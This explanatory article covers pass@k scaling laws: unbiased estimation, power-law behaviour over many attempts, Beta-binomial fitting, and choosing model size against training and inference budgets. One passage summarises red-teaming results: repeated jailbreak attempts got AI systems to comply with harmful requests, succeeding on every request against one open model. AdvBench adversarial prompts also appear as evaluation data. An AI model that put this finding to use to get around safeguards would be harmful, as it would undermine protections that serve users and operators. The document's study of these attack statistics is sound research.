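# Scaling laws for pass@k: forecasting a model's accuracy and choosing which model to train

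## Pass@k, training compute and scaling laws

Pass@k is the probability that a language model solves a problem in at least one of k independent attempts, averaged over the problems in a benchmark. Some authors call it coverage. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements of many trained models, that relates a model's performance to resources such as its size or the amount of text it was trained on. Researchers first fitted scaling laws to models' error at predicting text, and more recently to pass@k, which is closer to what people want from a model that writes programs or solves mathematics problems.

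### Training a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It has N parameters, the adjustable numbers that its behaviour depends on. Pretraining sets their values by running the network on a very large body of text, D tokens in all. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not been further trained to follow instructions.

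The loss measures how well the model predicts text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/4 would have a loss of 1.39. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, but no model reaches zero because text is not fully predictable.

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that pretraining takes. Running the network forward takes about two operations per parameter per token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so C ≈ 6ND for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. The largest model in Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, processed 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (12 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) =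 2.16 × 10²² FLOP. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared this approximation with an itemised count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the itemised count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. Generating text needs only the forward run, so each generated token takes about 2N operations.

Developers usually save copies of a model's parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals during pretraining, so one training run can stand in for many models with the same N and different D. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) chose Pythia because they knew of no other public model family with known token counts and checkpoints spread densely over both N and D. Pythia's checkpoints span about five orders of magnitude of compute.

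Using checkpoints this way saves a lot of money, but checkpoints differ slightly from finished models. Training runs normally lower the learning rate towards the end, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that a checkpoint from midway through a long run has a higher loss than a model trained on the same number of tokens with a schedule set for that length. Laws fitted to intermediate checkpoints may therefore be somewhat pessimistic about short runs.

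### What pass@k measures

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test Codex, an OpenAI model trained further on public code. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written programming problems, each with unit tests that run the submitted program and check its output. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% when it had 100 attempts at each and only one had to pass the tests.

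Let p be the probability that one attempt by a given model solves a given problem. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The benchmark figure is the average of this quantity over all problems. Chen and colleagues print three HumanEval problems on which Codex has success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. If those three were the whole benchmark, the formula would give:

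| Success probability p | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Average (benchmark pass@k) | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

Averaging the three probabilities before applying the formula would give 0.99 at ten attempts instead of 0.63. The hard problems lower the true average, which is also why pass@k on a real benchmark rises much more slowly with k than the formula for a single problem suggests.

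The value of p depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. The most important setting is temperature, which controls how often the model picks tokens other than the most likely ones. For a 679-million-parameter Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts, since more varied answers help when only one has to be right. Two pass@k figures are comparable only if they use the same settings, or if each uses settings tuned for its own k.

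Pass@k also assumes a verifier that can pick the correct answer out of the k. Unit tests do this for code. Without them, accuracy can be far below pass@k. A further-trained version of Codex produced at least one correct program in 100 samples for 77.5% of the problems, but choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token under the model solved only 44.5%.

### Estimating it from samples

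Nobody knows p exactly, so pass@k has to come from samples. The obvious method is to draw k answers per problem once and record whether any is correct. Each problem then contributes only a 0 or a 1, and a second run could easily come out differently. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number of answers, n, count the s correct ones, and compute

pass@k ≈ 1 − choose(n − s, k) / choose(n, k),

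where choose(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible k-answer subsets that contain no correct answer.

Suppose a model gives 10 answers to a problem and 2 are correct. Of the 120 ways to pick 3 of the 10 answers, 56 include only wrong answers, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120 = 0.53. A single draw of three answers would have given an estimate of either 0 or 1.

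The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average whatever p is. Any k of the n answers are k independent attempts, so each subset has a probability of (1 − p)^k of being all wrong. Averaging over subsets leaves that expected value unchanged and removes much of the random variation. Plugging the observed success rate into the formula, 1 − (1 − s/n)^k, gives a different result, which is 0.49 in the example. Chen and colleagues show that this method consistently underestimates pass@k and that the gap doesn't fully close even when n is more than five times k, so a model can appear to improve just because someone sampled it more.

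One set of n samples per problem is also enough to estimate pass@k for every k up to n. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which 50 of 200 answers are correct, which yields a pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@10 of about 0.94 with no further sampling. Estimating pass@10,000 takes at least 10,000 answers per problem, so the Pythia experiments used a random subset of 128 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks to limit the computation. If none of the n answers is correct, the estimate is zero for every k, whether the model can never solve the problem or would solve it once in a million attempts.

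### How it differs from multiple-choice accuracy

Many well-known benchmarks are multiple-choice, and scaling research has relied on them heavily. A common way to score them is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed options and mark the question correct if the right option has the highest probability. The result depends on the wrong options as much as on the right one, and because the model doesn't generate any samples, there is no k to vary.

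For pass@k, the model has to produce the answer itself, and its score on each problem is a probability that can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Guessing gets 25% on four-option questions, whereas a weak model asked to write a program or work out a sum may score almost exactly zero. It would make little sense to sample repeated answers to a four-option question, since ten random guesses include the right letter 94% of the time.

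### Power laws and the Chinchilla result

Most scaling laws are power laws with an irreducible term:

error = E + K / x^α.

x is the resource, and E is the part of the error that, according to the fit, no amount of x will remove. The rest shrinks by a constant factor each time x grows by a constant factor. With α = 0.3, multiplying x by ten halves the removable part, and halving it again takes another factor of ten. On a log-log plot, the curve is a straight line if E is zero and flattens out if E is positive. It is hard to estimate E from small models whose error is far above it, which is one reason extrapolation is risky.

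The best-known law of this kind dates from 2022. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

loss = E + A/N^β + B/D^γ.

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the added loss from the network's finite size, and the third is the added loss from finite training. The fitted values were E = 1.69, β = 0.34 and γ = 0.28.

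The law gives the model size that minimizes loss for a fixed training compute, C = 6ND. With C fixed, doubling the parameters means halving the tokens. The loss is lowest when βA/N^β = γB/D^γ, where making the model slightly larger would lower the loss exactly as much as the shorter training would raise it. Because β and γ are close, N and D should grow at about the same rate, each roughly as the square root of C. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended in 2020 that a tenfold increase in compute go toward 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens.

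DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb. A model is called compute-optimal if its training compute is split between parameters and tokens in the best way.

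Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure in the Chinchilla paper and found that the paper's printed formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, not the well-known 20. The fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents had increased the error. Their corrected fit, with E = 1.82, β = 0.35 and γ = 0.37, does give about 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, then found that the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that the ratio stayed near 20 whichever count they used.

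It is less settled whether the ratio holds at every scale. Two analyses of Farseer, a newer collection of training runs, reach different conclusions. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) finds that the optimal N grows as the square root of compute, which would keep the ratio constant, while *Skaling* (2026) finds that the ratio falls as compute grows. It seems safest to treat 20 as a calibration from one laboratory's 2022 data that has held up well.

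### Overtrained models

Even where the rule of 20 tokens per parameter is right, it is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) stress in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. It doesn't account for the cost of using the model. A model trained on more tokens per parameter than the compute-optimal split is called overtrained, though the term doesn't imply a mistake.

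Their figures for N and D include those for three models that happen to have used similar amounts of training compute. The last column shows the result of putting those figures into the corrected law of Besiroglu and colleagues. For Meta's Llama 3, this result is only an illustration, since Meta used different data.

| Model | N | D | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (6ND) | FLOP per generated token (2N) | Loss from the law |
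|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | about 1 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 560 billion | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 140 billion | 1.97 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about 1,875 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 16 billion | 2.02 |

By this reckoning, the smallest model's loss is 0.05 higher than Chinchilla's, but it uses about a ninth as much compute per generated token. Developers have overwhelmingly accepted that tradeoff. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 257 base models with published sizes and token counts. Among ordinary (dense) models of 1 to 10 billion parameters, the median was 1,040 tokens per parameter, about 50 times the rule of thumb.

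The compute needed to generate each answer matters more when a user plans to draw a hundred of them, so choosing a model by pass@k means taking sampling compute into account. The scaling law also needs a small change, because pass@k rises as models improve. In their Pythia work, Schaeffer and colleagues therefore fit its negative logarithm, which falls towards zero like an error. An irreducible term of 0.5 on that scale would mean that no amount of training could raise pass@k above 61%.

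Schaeffer and colleagues use such laws to forecast the pass@k that a specified model will reach. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, use them to work out which model a developer should train and how many answers to generate per problem within a given budget.

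## How accuracy grows with the number of attempts

For a fixed model, pass@k depends only on k and on how the success probability p varies from problem to problem. For a single problem, the miss rate (the chance that all k attempts fail) is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. At p = 0.1, it is 35% after ten attempts and 0.003% after a hundred. The average miss rate over a benchmark usually falls far more slowly because of the hardest problems.

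### Ten thousand attempts per problem

People usually give a language model one attempt at a problem. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave models up to 10,000. They used five benchmarks: GSM8K (school-level word problems), MATH (harder mathematics problems), MiniF2F-MATH (problems stated for the proof checker Lean), CodeContests (competitive programming) and SWE-bench Lite (real issues from software projects on GitHub). For the first three they took 128, 128 and 130 problems. An attempt on SWE-bench Lite is a whole session of navigating and editing a codebase, so there they stopped at 250. Some of the gains were very large:

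| Benchmark | Model | Attempts | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 1 → 250 | 15.9% → 56% |
| CodeContests | Gemma-2B | 1 → 10,000 | 0.02% → 7.1% |
| MATH | Pythia-160M | 1 → 10,000 | 0.27% → 57% |
| MATH | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100 → 10,000 | 82.9% → 98.44% |

The best single-attempt system on SWE-bench Lite at the time solved 43% of the problems. More attempts could substitute for a bigger model. At equal inference compute, Llama 3 8B had a higher pass@k than Llama 3 70B on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F-MATH, though the 70B model almost always did better on CodeContests.

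On the coding and proof benchmarks, a program checks every answer, so a user could get these gains in practice. The GSM8K and MATH figures depend on a verifier that already knows the right answer. Brown and colleagues also tried picking one answer by majority vote or with a reward model, a model trained to score answers. With these methods, increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH at most from 40.50% to 41.41%.

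Lucky guesses are another worry at very large k. Both word-problem benchmarks score only the final answer, and a model that guessed whole numbers below 1,000 at random would almost certainly hit any answer in that range within 10,000 tries. Brown and colleagues read 105 worked solutions in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had reached the listed answer to a GSM8K problem, and over 90% had sound reasoning. Among problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were sound, and three of the other four were for a problem whose reference answer was wrong. This suggests that lucky guesses are uncommon for a competent model on fairly easy problems, but it is much weaker evidence about Pythia-160M, a tiny base model that reached 57% on MATH.

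For most models and tasks, the curves roughly followed

−log pass@k ≈ A / k^δ,

where A and δ are constants fitted separately for each model and benchmark. This is a power law in k without an irreducible term. The fit was noticeably poor in some cases, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH. Brown and colleagues also noticed that models from one family trace similar curves when k is on a logarithmic axis, with weaker models shifted to the right. Moving from one level of pass@k to another therefore took about the same multiple of attempts for each of them.

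### Why the average falls as a power law

Llama-3-8B-Instruct's miss rate on MATH was 17.1% after 100 attempts and 1.56%, or two problems out of 128, after 10,000. If every problem had the same chance p of being solved on each attempt, the miss rate after 10,000 attempts would have been 0.171^100, or about 10^−77, because 10,000 attempts amount to 100 batches of 100.

After k attempts, a problem with a success probability of p = 5/k per attempt has a miss rate of about 0.7%, one with p = 1/k about 37%, and one with p = 0.1/k about 90%. The benchmark's miss rate is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. Ten times as many attempts lower that threshold tenfold. If each tenfold drop halves the share of problems below the threshold, each tenfold increase in k halves the benchmark's miss rate. This is a power law with δ = 0.3, even though the miss rate on each problem still falls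 exponentially.

Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, give a short derivation of the exact result. Suppose that for small p, the density of problems (the share of the benchmark per unit of p) is about c × p^(δ−1), where c is a constant. The miss rate is the average of (1 − p)^k over the benchmark. At large k, only problems with small p contribute, and for these (1 − p)^k ≈ e^(−kp). So

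miss rate ≈ c ∫ p^(δ−1) e^(−kp) dp = c Γ(δ) k^(−δ).

The second step substitutes u = kp, which takes the factor k^(−δ) outside the integral and leaves the gamma function Γ(δ), which doesn't depend on k. Since −log(1 − x) ≈ x for small x, −log pass@k nearly equals the miss rate once the miss rate is small, and so follows the same power law.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved the converse as well, so at large k, −log pass@k falls as k^(−δ) if and only if the density of p behaves like p^(δ−1) near zero. The converse requires some mild conditions, including that the density is well-behaved near zero and that no positive fraction of problems has p exactly 0.

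The theorem shows which benchmarks will give a power law. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, pass@k is exactly 1 − 1/(k + 1), so δ = 1. A δ below 1 means that problems become more concentrated as p approaches 0. If p is spread evenly between 0.05 and 1, the miss rate eventually falls exponentially, because no problem has p below 0.05.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the Pythia runs on MATH from *Large Language Monkeys* and on earlier data from Hughes and colleagues, who repeatedly tried to make AI systems comply with 159 harmful requests. In both datasets, −log pass@k fell exponentially on individual problems, and the estimated values of p were concentrated near zero, as the theorem requires. The fitted δ rose from 0.19 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.37 for the largest, so the curves within that family are similar in shape but not identical. For text attacks on six commercial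 systems, δ was between 0.26 and 0.49.

Llama 3 8B was an exception in the second set. Attacks on it succeeded on every request within the sampling budget, so there was no tail of very hard requests, and the negative log of the success rate fell faster than any power law.

The power law is approximate even where it holds. For Pythia-160M, the fit has A = 6.59 and δ = 0.28, which implies a pass@1 of 0.14% and a pass@10,000 of 61%, but the measured figures were 0.27% and 57%. The law also can't hold for every k on a finite benchmark. If p for the hardest of the 128 problems is above zero, the miss rate must start falling exponentially once k is well past 1/p.

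It is unclear why the spread of difficulty so often has the shape that produces a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to be interested in data that show a neat power law. To the extent that the second explanation is right, power laws are less common than the literature makes them look.

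### The Beta model of difficulty

It helps to have a formula for the whole curve as well as its tail. The usual choice is to assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. Its density is

p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1) / B(a, b),

where a and b are positive numbers that set the shape. The beta function B(a, b) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The mean is a/(a + b), and near zero the density behaves like p^(a−1), so the theorem gives δ = a.

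The Beta distribution is convenient because multiplying its density by (1 − p)^k only changes the exponent of (1 − p) from b − 1 to b + k − 1. The average of (1 − p)^k is therefore another beta function over the original one:

pass@k = 1 − B(a, b + k) / B(a, b).

The miss rate is Γ(a + b)Γ(b + k) / [Γ(b)Γ(a + b + k)], where Γ is the gamma function. For large k, the ratio Γ(b + k)/Γ(a + b + k) is close to k^(−a), so the miss rate falls roughly in proportion to k^(−a).

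If a = 0.3 and b = 2.7, the average p is 0.1. The table compares a benchmark with this spread of difficulty to one where every problem has p = 0.1.

| k | pass@k, Beta(0.3, 2.7) | Miss rate, Beta(0.3, 2.7) | pass@k if every p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 10 | 39% | 61% | 65% |
| 100 | 68% | 32% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 16% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 8% | over 99.9% |

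Both benchmarks have a pass@1 of 10%, but by 100 attempts they are 32 points apart. From ten attempts onward, each tenfold increase in k roughly halves the first benchmark's miss rate, since 10^0.3 ≈ 2. Its miss rate after k attempts is again close to the share of problems with p below 1/k. After 100 attempts the miss rate is 32%, and about 36% of the problems have p below 0.01.

There is reason to expect a Beta distribution among the problems that matter at large k, even if the benchmark as a whole doesn't follow one. Meir and colleagues show that among problems still unsolved after n attempts each, the density of the success probability p is proportional to the original density times (1 − p)^n. If the original density behaves like p^(δ−1) near zero, the new density approaches a Beta distribution with parameters δ and n + 1 as n grows, regardless of how the easy problems are distributed.

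When the exponent a is 1 or less, the average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen problem is infinite, because the hardest problems take so long. A user who works on each problem until it is solved will therefore get stuck. Meir and colleagues say that exponents below 1 are more common, and they recommend working in rounds, with one attempt at each unsolved problem per round. For a small Llama model on GSM8K, one round solved 81% of the problems, while the same number of attempts spent on one problem at a time solved 34%. On SWE-bench Lite, working in rounds took 17 to 36 times fewer attempts to solve the same number of issues.

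### Estimating large-k accuracy from few samples

Chen and colleagues' estimator needs at least k answers per problem, so measuring pass@10,000 on 128 problems takes at least 1.28 million answers. With n answers per problem, any estimate of pass@k for k larger than n is an extrapolation.

The obvious approach is to estimate pass@k for every k up to n and extend a curve through the points. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, give four reasons why this misleads:

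- The points aren't independent. For each problem, the estimates at all values of k come from the same count of correct answers, so an unlucky count shifts the whole curve.
- The points aren't equally noisy, although ordinary regression treats them as if they were. With p = 0.01 and 100 answers, the standard deviation of the estimate for that problem is 0.01 at k = 1 and 0.48 at k = 100.
- Some benchmarks don't follow a power law at all.
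- Where a power law does hold, it holds at large k, and the measured points are at small k.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives the estimator's full distribution for a finite number of runs, so the size of the noise can be calculated.

The fourth problem remains even with perfect data. In the Beta(0.3, 2.7) example, a power law for −log pass@k that passes through the exact values at k = 1 and k = 10 predicts a miss rate of 6.2% at 10,000 attempts, but the true rate is 8.2%. The fitted exponent is 0.39 instead of 0.3 because, at small k, −log pass@k is well above the miss rate and falls faster than it does.

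The alternative is to estimate the distribution of p and calculate pass@k from that. Schaeffer and colleagues had tried this in their paper on the power-law theorem. In tests on synthetic data, their method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of curve fitting. But the method sorted the problems' observed success rates into bins before fitting a distribution. Kazdan and colleagues (Schaeffer among them) later found that the binning gave too much weight to very small p, so the method consistently underestimated pass@k at large k.

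Kazdan and colleagues instead fit the raw counts. Suppose a problem has s correct answers out of n. If its p came from a Beta(a, b) distribution, the probability of that count is

choose(n, s) × B(a + s, b + n − s) / B(a, b).

The Beta-binomial distribution gives the probability of each problem's number of correct answers. The method multiplies these probabilities over all problems, finds the a and b that make the product largest, and puts those values into the formula for pass@k. It doesn't assume that p = 0 for a problem with ten failures in ten attempts. Under Beta(0.3, 2.7), 61% of problems would have that record, even though p is above zero for all of them.

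A fitted Beta distribution can also give predictions for individual problems. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) does this with a distribution fitted to 57 problems for each model. After s successes in n attempts at a problem, the distribution of its success probability p becomes Beta(a + s, b + n − s). In the running example, if the model has failed a problem in all ten attempts, the expected p is 2.3%, and the model has a 48% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 further attempts.

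The second part of Kazdan and colleagues' method allocates samples among the problems. Nearly all the information about large-k accuracy is in the hard problems, and it makes little difference whether an easy problem has p = 0.25 or 0.75. Each new attempt therefore goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, or, if several are tied, to the one among them with the fewest attempts. Until every problem has one success, this schedule matches the one Meir and colleagues recommend for solving as many problems as possible.

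For a simpler estimator, and assuming that p is already known, Kazdan and colleagues show that the best number of attempts on a problem is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2k−1), which is largest at p = 1/(2k). To predict pass@100, a problem with p = 0.005 should get about 30 times as many attempts as one with p = 0.05. They only conjecture that a similar result holds for the Beta-binomial method.

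The tests covered MATH, CodeContests and AdvBench (a set of adversarial prompts), with three to six models on each. Each problem had 10,000 recorded attempts, enough to give a reliable true value for pass@k. The method used at most 10,000 attempts per benchmark, or about 78 per problem on 128 problems, which is less than 1% of the full data, to predict pass@k for k between 100 and 10,000. Its predictions were as good as or better than those of the two older methods throughout, and for some models its mean squared error was more than ten times lower.

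The comparison with curve fitting may somewhat overstate the advantage of Kazdan and colleagues' method. As the paper writes the regression, it fits pass@k itself as a power of k, which often led to predictions above 100% that they capped at 100%. The form that Brown and colleagues used, −log pass@k ≈ A/k^δ, can't give predictions above 100%, so it might have done better. Kazdan and colleagues also couldn't isolate the effect of adaptive sampling on the real benchmarks, so it is hard to say how much it contributed. On synthetic data, it helped a lot when a few very hard problems were mixed with many easy ones, and hardly at all when most problems were hard.

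To estimate only the exponent δ, it is enough to run rounds in which each unsolved problem gets one attempt. Under the Beta model, the number of problems left after n rounds, divided by the number solved in the next round, grows linearly with n, with slope 1/δ. Meir and colleagues used about 15 rounds on HumanEval with a small Llama model and got δ = 0.34, the same value they got by fitting the directly measured curve at high k.

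### Problems with a success probability of zero

All of this changes if the model has no chance of solving a share z of the benchmark's problems, so that p is exactly zero for them. Pass@k then can never exceed 1 − z, and −log pass@k levels off at an irreducible term, −log(1 − z). If a tenth of the problems were impossible and the rest followed Beta(0.3, 2.7), pass@100 would be 61% and pass@10,000 would be 83%, with a ceiling of 90%.

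A Beta distribution has no group of problems with p exactly 0, so its pass@k approaches 100% as k grows. If a is very small, pass@k can still appear to level off below 100% over a limited range of k. Kazdan and colleagues tested their method on an artificial benchmark where half the problems had p = 0.3 and half had p = 0, which made the true pass@1,000 50%. When they divided the attempts equally among the problems, the method overestimated pass@k because it couldn't distinguish impossible problems from hard ones. With adaptive sampling, most attempts went to the impossible problems, and the estimate quickly approached the true value.

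For a language model, p is rarely exactly zero. Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every sequence of tokens some probability would solve every problem if given unlimited attempts. In practice, a p of one in a billion might as well be zero. None of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts, but a problem with no successes in 10,000 attempts could still have a p of up to about 0.0003.

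Some apparent ceilings come from errors in the benchmark. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved all but one of the 128 GSM8K problems within 10,000 attempts each, and the reference answer to the remaining problem was wrong. Brown and colleagues found that for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, at least one solution that the benchmark lists as correct failed the tests. Errors can also raise pass@k. They found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code, so a faulty solution may pass by luck, and more attempts make this more likely.

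## Predicting a given model and choosing a model to train

Researchers can estimate pass@k before training, either to predict how well a planned model will do or to choose which model to train.

### The two questions

Let f(N, D, k) be the true pass@k, on some benchmark, of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, and let f̂(N, D, k) be a fitted law's estimate of it. To forecast a given model's pass@k, we compute f̂(N, D, k) for the given N, D and k.

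The optimisation question takes budgets as given: C for training and C_inf for inference. Roberts and colleagues write it as

maximise f̂(N, D, k) subject to 6ND ≤ C and 2Nk ≤ C_inf.

The answer is a set of values for N, D and k. The inference budget is per generated token, so the comparison assumes that all models write answers of about the same length. Extra training tokens and extra attempts never lower the estimate, so the best choice uses both budgets in full, with D = C/(6N) and k = C_inf/(2N). That leaves only N to search over. With the same budgets, a smaller model gets more training tokens and more attempts.

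Roberts and colleagues use this distinction to set their work apart from the Pythia study by Schaeffer and colleagues, which Roberts and colleagues say only makes forecasts.

This is accurate about k. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a separate law for each value of k and count only training compute, so their laws can't be used to weigh the benefit of more attempts against the compute they require. It is less fair about N and D. One section of the Pythia paper holds k fixed and derives the N and D that give the highest pass@k for a given amount of training compute, along with how much worse other splits do. That is an optimisation, though a narrower one. Roberts and colleagues also make forecasts, since they test their laws by predicting the accuracy of 21 newly trained models. Predicting a given model and choosing one to train are two uses of a law, and any formula for f̂(N, D, k) can be used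 for both.

### Two models with the same training cost

Suppose a developer has 1.2 × 10²² FLOP for training and two candidates. The large model has 10 billion parameters and would see 200 billion tokens. The small one has 1 billion parameters and would see 2 trillion tokens. Suppose also that the per-problem success probability p would follow a Beta(0.4, 1.6) distribution for the large model and Beta(0.3, 2.2) for the small one. These figures are invented, but the formula for pass@k under a Beta distribution then gives exact results:

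| Attempts per problem | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 12% |
| 10 | 58% | 43% |
| 100 | 82% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 85% |

A perfect forecaster would report one cell of this table. In every row, the large model is better.

But an attempt by the small model uses a tenth as much sampling compute, so it can make 100 attempts with the same compute as 10 by the large model. It then scores 70%, compared with the large model's 58%. The small model needs 31 attempts to match the large model's 10, which takes less than a third of the sampling compute.

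The small model's lead shrinks as the inference budget grows. It is down to about two points when the large model makes 100 attempts and the small model makes 1,000. The large model is ahead once it can make more than about 470 attempts, because its miss rate eventually falls as k^(−0.4), while the small model's falls only as k^(−0.3). So even with perfect knowledge of both models, the developer can't choose between them without knowing the inference budget.

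The ranking of real models may change with k, even when all of them are compared at the same k. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) compared seven weak models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on which the models averaged between 1.7% and 3.0%. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The ranking by pass@5 agreed fairly well with the ranking by average accuracy (τ = 0.62), but the ranking by pass@50 hardly agreed with it (τ = 0.05). On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, another seven weak models ranked the same by pass@k as by average accuracy, up to k = 50. The models in each set were nearly tied, so these results are better evidence that rankings can change with k than that they usually do.

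### Which errors matter for which question

Return to the invented example, with 10 attempts for the large model and 100 for the small one, and consider two imperfect laws:

| | Large model, 10 attempts | Small model, 100 attempts | Model chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 58% | 70% | Small |
| Law A | 43% | 52% | Small |
| Law B | 66% | 62% | Large |

Law A overestimates −log pass@k by 0.3 for both models. Its pass@k forecasts are 15 and 18 points too low, which would make it a poor forecasting tool, but a developer who relies on it still trains the better model. Law B overestimates the benefit of parameters and underestimates the benefit of training tokens. Its forecasts are off by only 8 points each, but in opposite directions, so a developer who relies on it trains the worse model and loses 12 points of pass@k.

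A scaling law leads to choosing the worse of two models only if its error on the gap between them is larger than the gap and has the opposite sign. An error that shifts the predictions for all candidates equally doesn't affect the choice.

The form of the law partly determines whether an error affects every forecast equally. In the simpler of Roberts and colleagues' two laws, −log pass@k has the same irreducible term for every N, D and k. An error in estimating that term shifts every forecast of −log pass@k by the same amount, so it doesn't change which model is chosen. Schaeffer and colleagues' laws have a different irreducible term for each k. Comparing a forecast for 10 attempts with one for 100 therefore involves two separately estimated terms, and there is no reason for their errors to cancel.

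Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found a similar problem with loss. They compared two versions of a language model that differed in where the network rescales its internal values, using models of 4 to 134 million parameters. The version that did worse at the tested sizes appeared to overtake the other at larger ones when each had its own irreducible term, but never when they shared one. At large enough sizes, comparing extrapolated laws amounts to comparing their estimated irreducible terms, and these estimates varied greatly between independent samples of training runs. Lourie and colleagues therefore gave more weight to comparisons near the tested sizes.

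Errors in how N trades against D are more dangerous, because forecasts may give no sign of them. Take a law with A/N^β + B/D^γ as its removable part, and suppose that both exponents are 0.35 and that every experiment used 20 tokens per parameter. Since D = 20N and 20^(−0.35) ≈ 0.35, the removable part is

(A + 0.35B) / N^0.35.

The experiments determine only the sum A + 0.35B, not A and B separately. If the two terms contribute equally at 20 tokens per parameter, that ratio is the best split of training compute. If the token term contributes twice as much as the parameter term there, the best split is about 145 tokens per parameter. Both versions of the law give exactly the same forecast for a model of any size trained at 20 tokens per parameter.

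When all the training runs use the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the data constrain a scaling law's coefficients only jointly, which makes forecasts at any other ratio uncertain. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) analyses this problem for several families of laws.

*Skaling* fits a plain power law in compute to the Farseer training runs, separately at each ratio of tokens to parameters, and uses it to predict the loss of the runs that used the most compute. Near the compute-optimal ratio, the power law's average error was 0.77%, lower than that of any law in parameters (N) and tokens (D). But such a law provides no way to compare ratios, so it can't be used to choose between them.

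The same paper compares the Chinchilla form with a law that has one extra exponent, which lets the effects of N and D interact. On the seven Farseer runs furthest beyond the fitting data, the two laws had almost the same average error, at 2.5% and 2.3% respectively. Yet the best ratios of tokens to parameters that they predict differ by a factor of about ten at an order of magnitude of compute beyond the data. The new law was clearly more accurate on less distant runs, which gave some evidence for preferring it, but the errors on the largest models alone would not have shown which law to use.

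The best recipe may also lie where nobody has trained a model. Roberts and colleagues found that their optimum lay outside the range of the existing checkpoints they had fitted, so they trained the 21 additional models. Schaeffer and colleagues left out some extremely overtrained Pythia checkpoints that earlier work had identified as abnormal. That is sensible when predicting a 12-billion-parameter model with 25 tokens per parameter, but those checkpoints matter most to someone deciding how far to overtrain.

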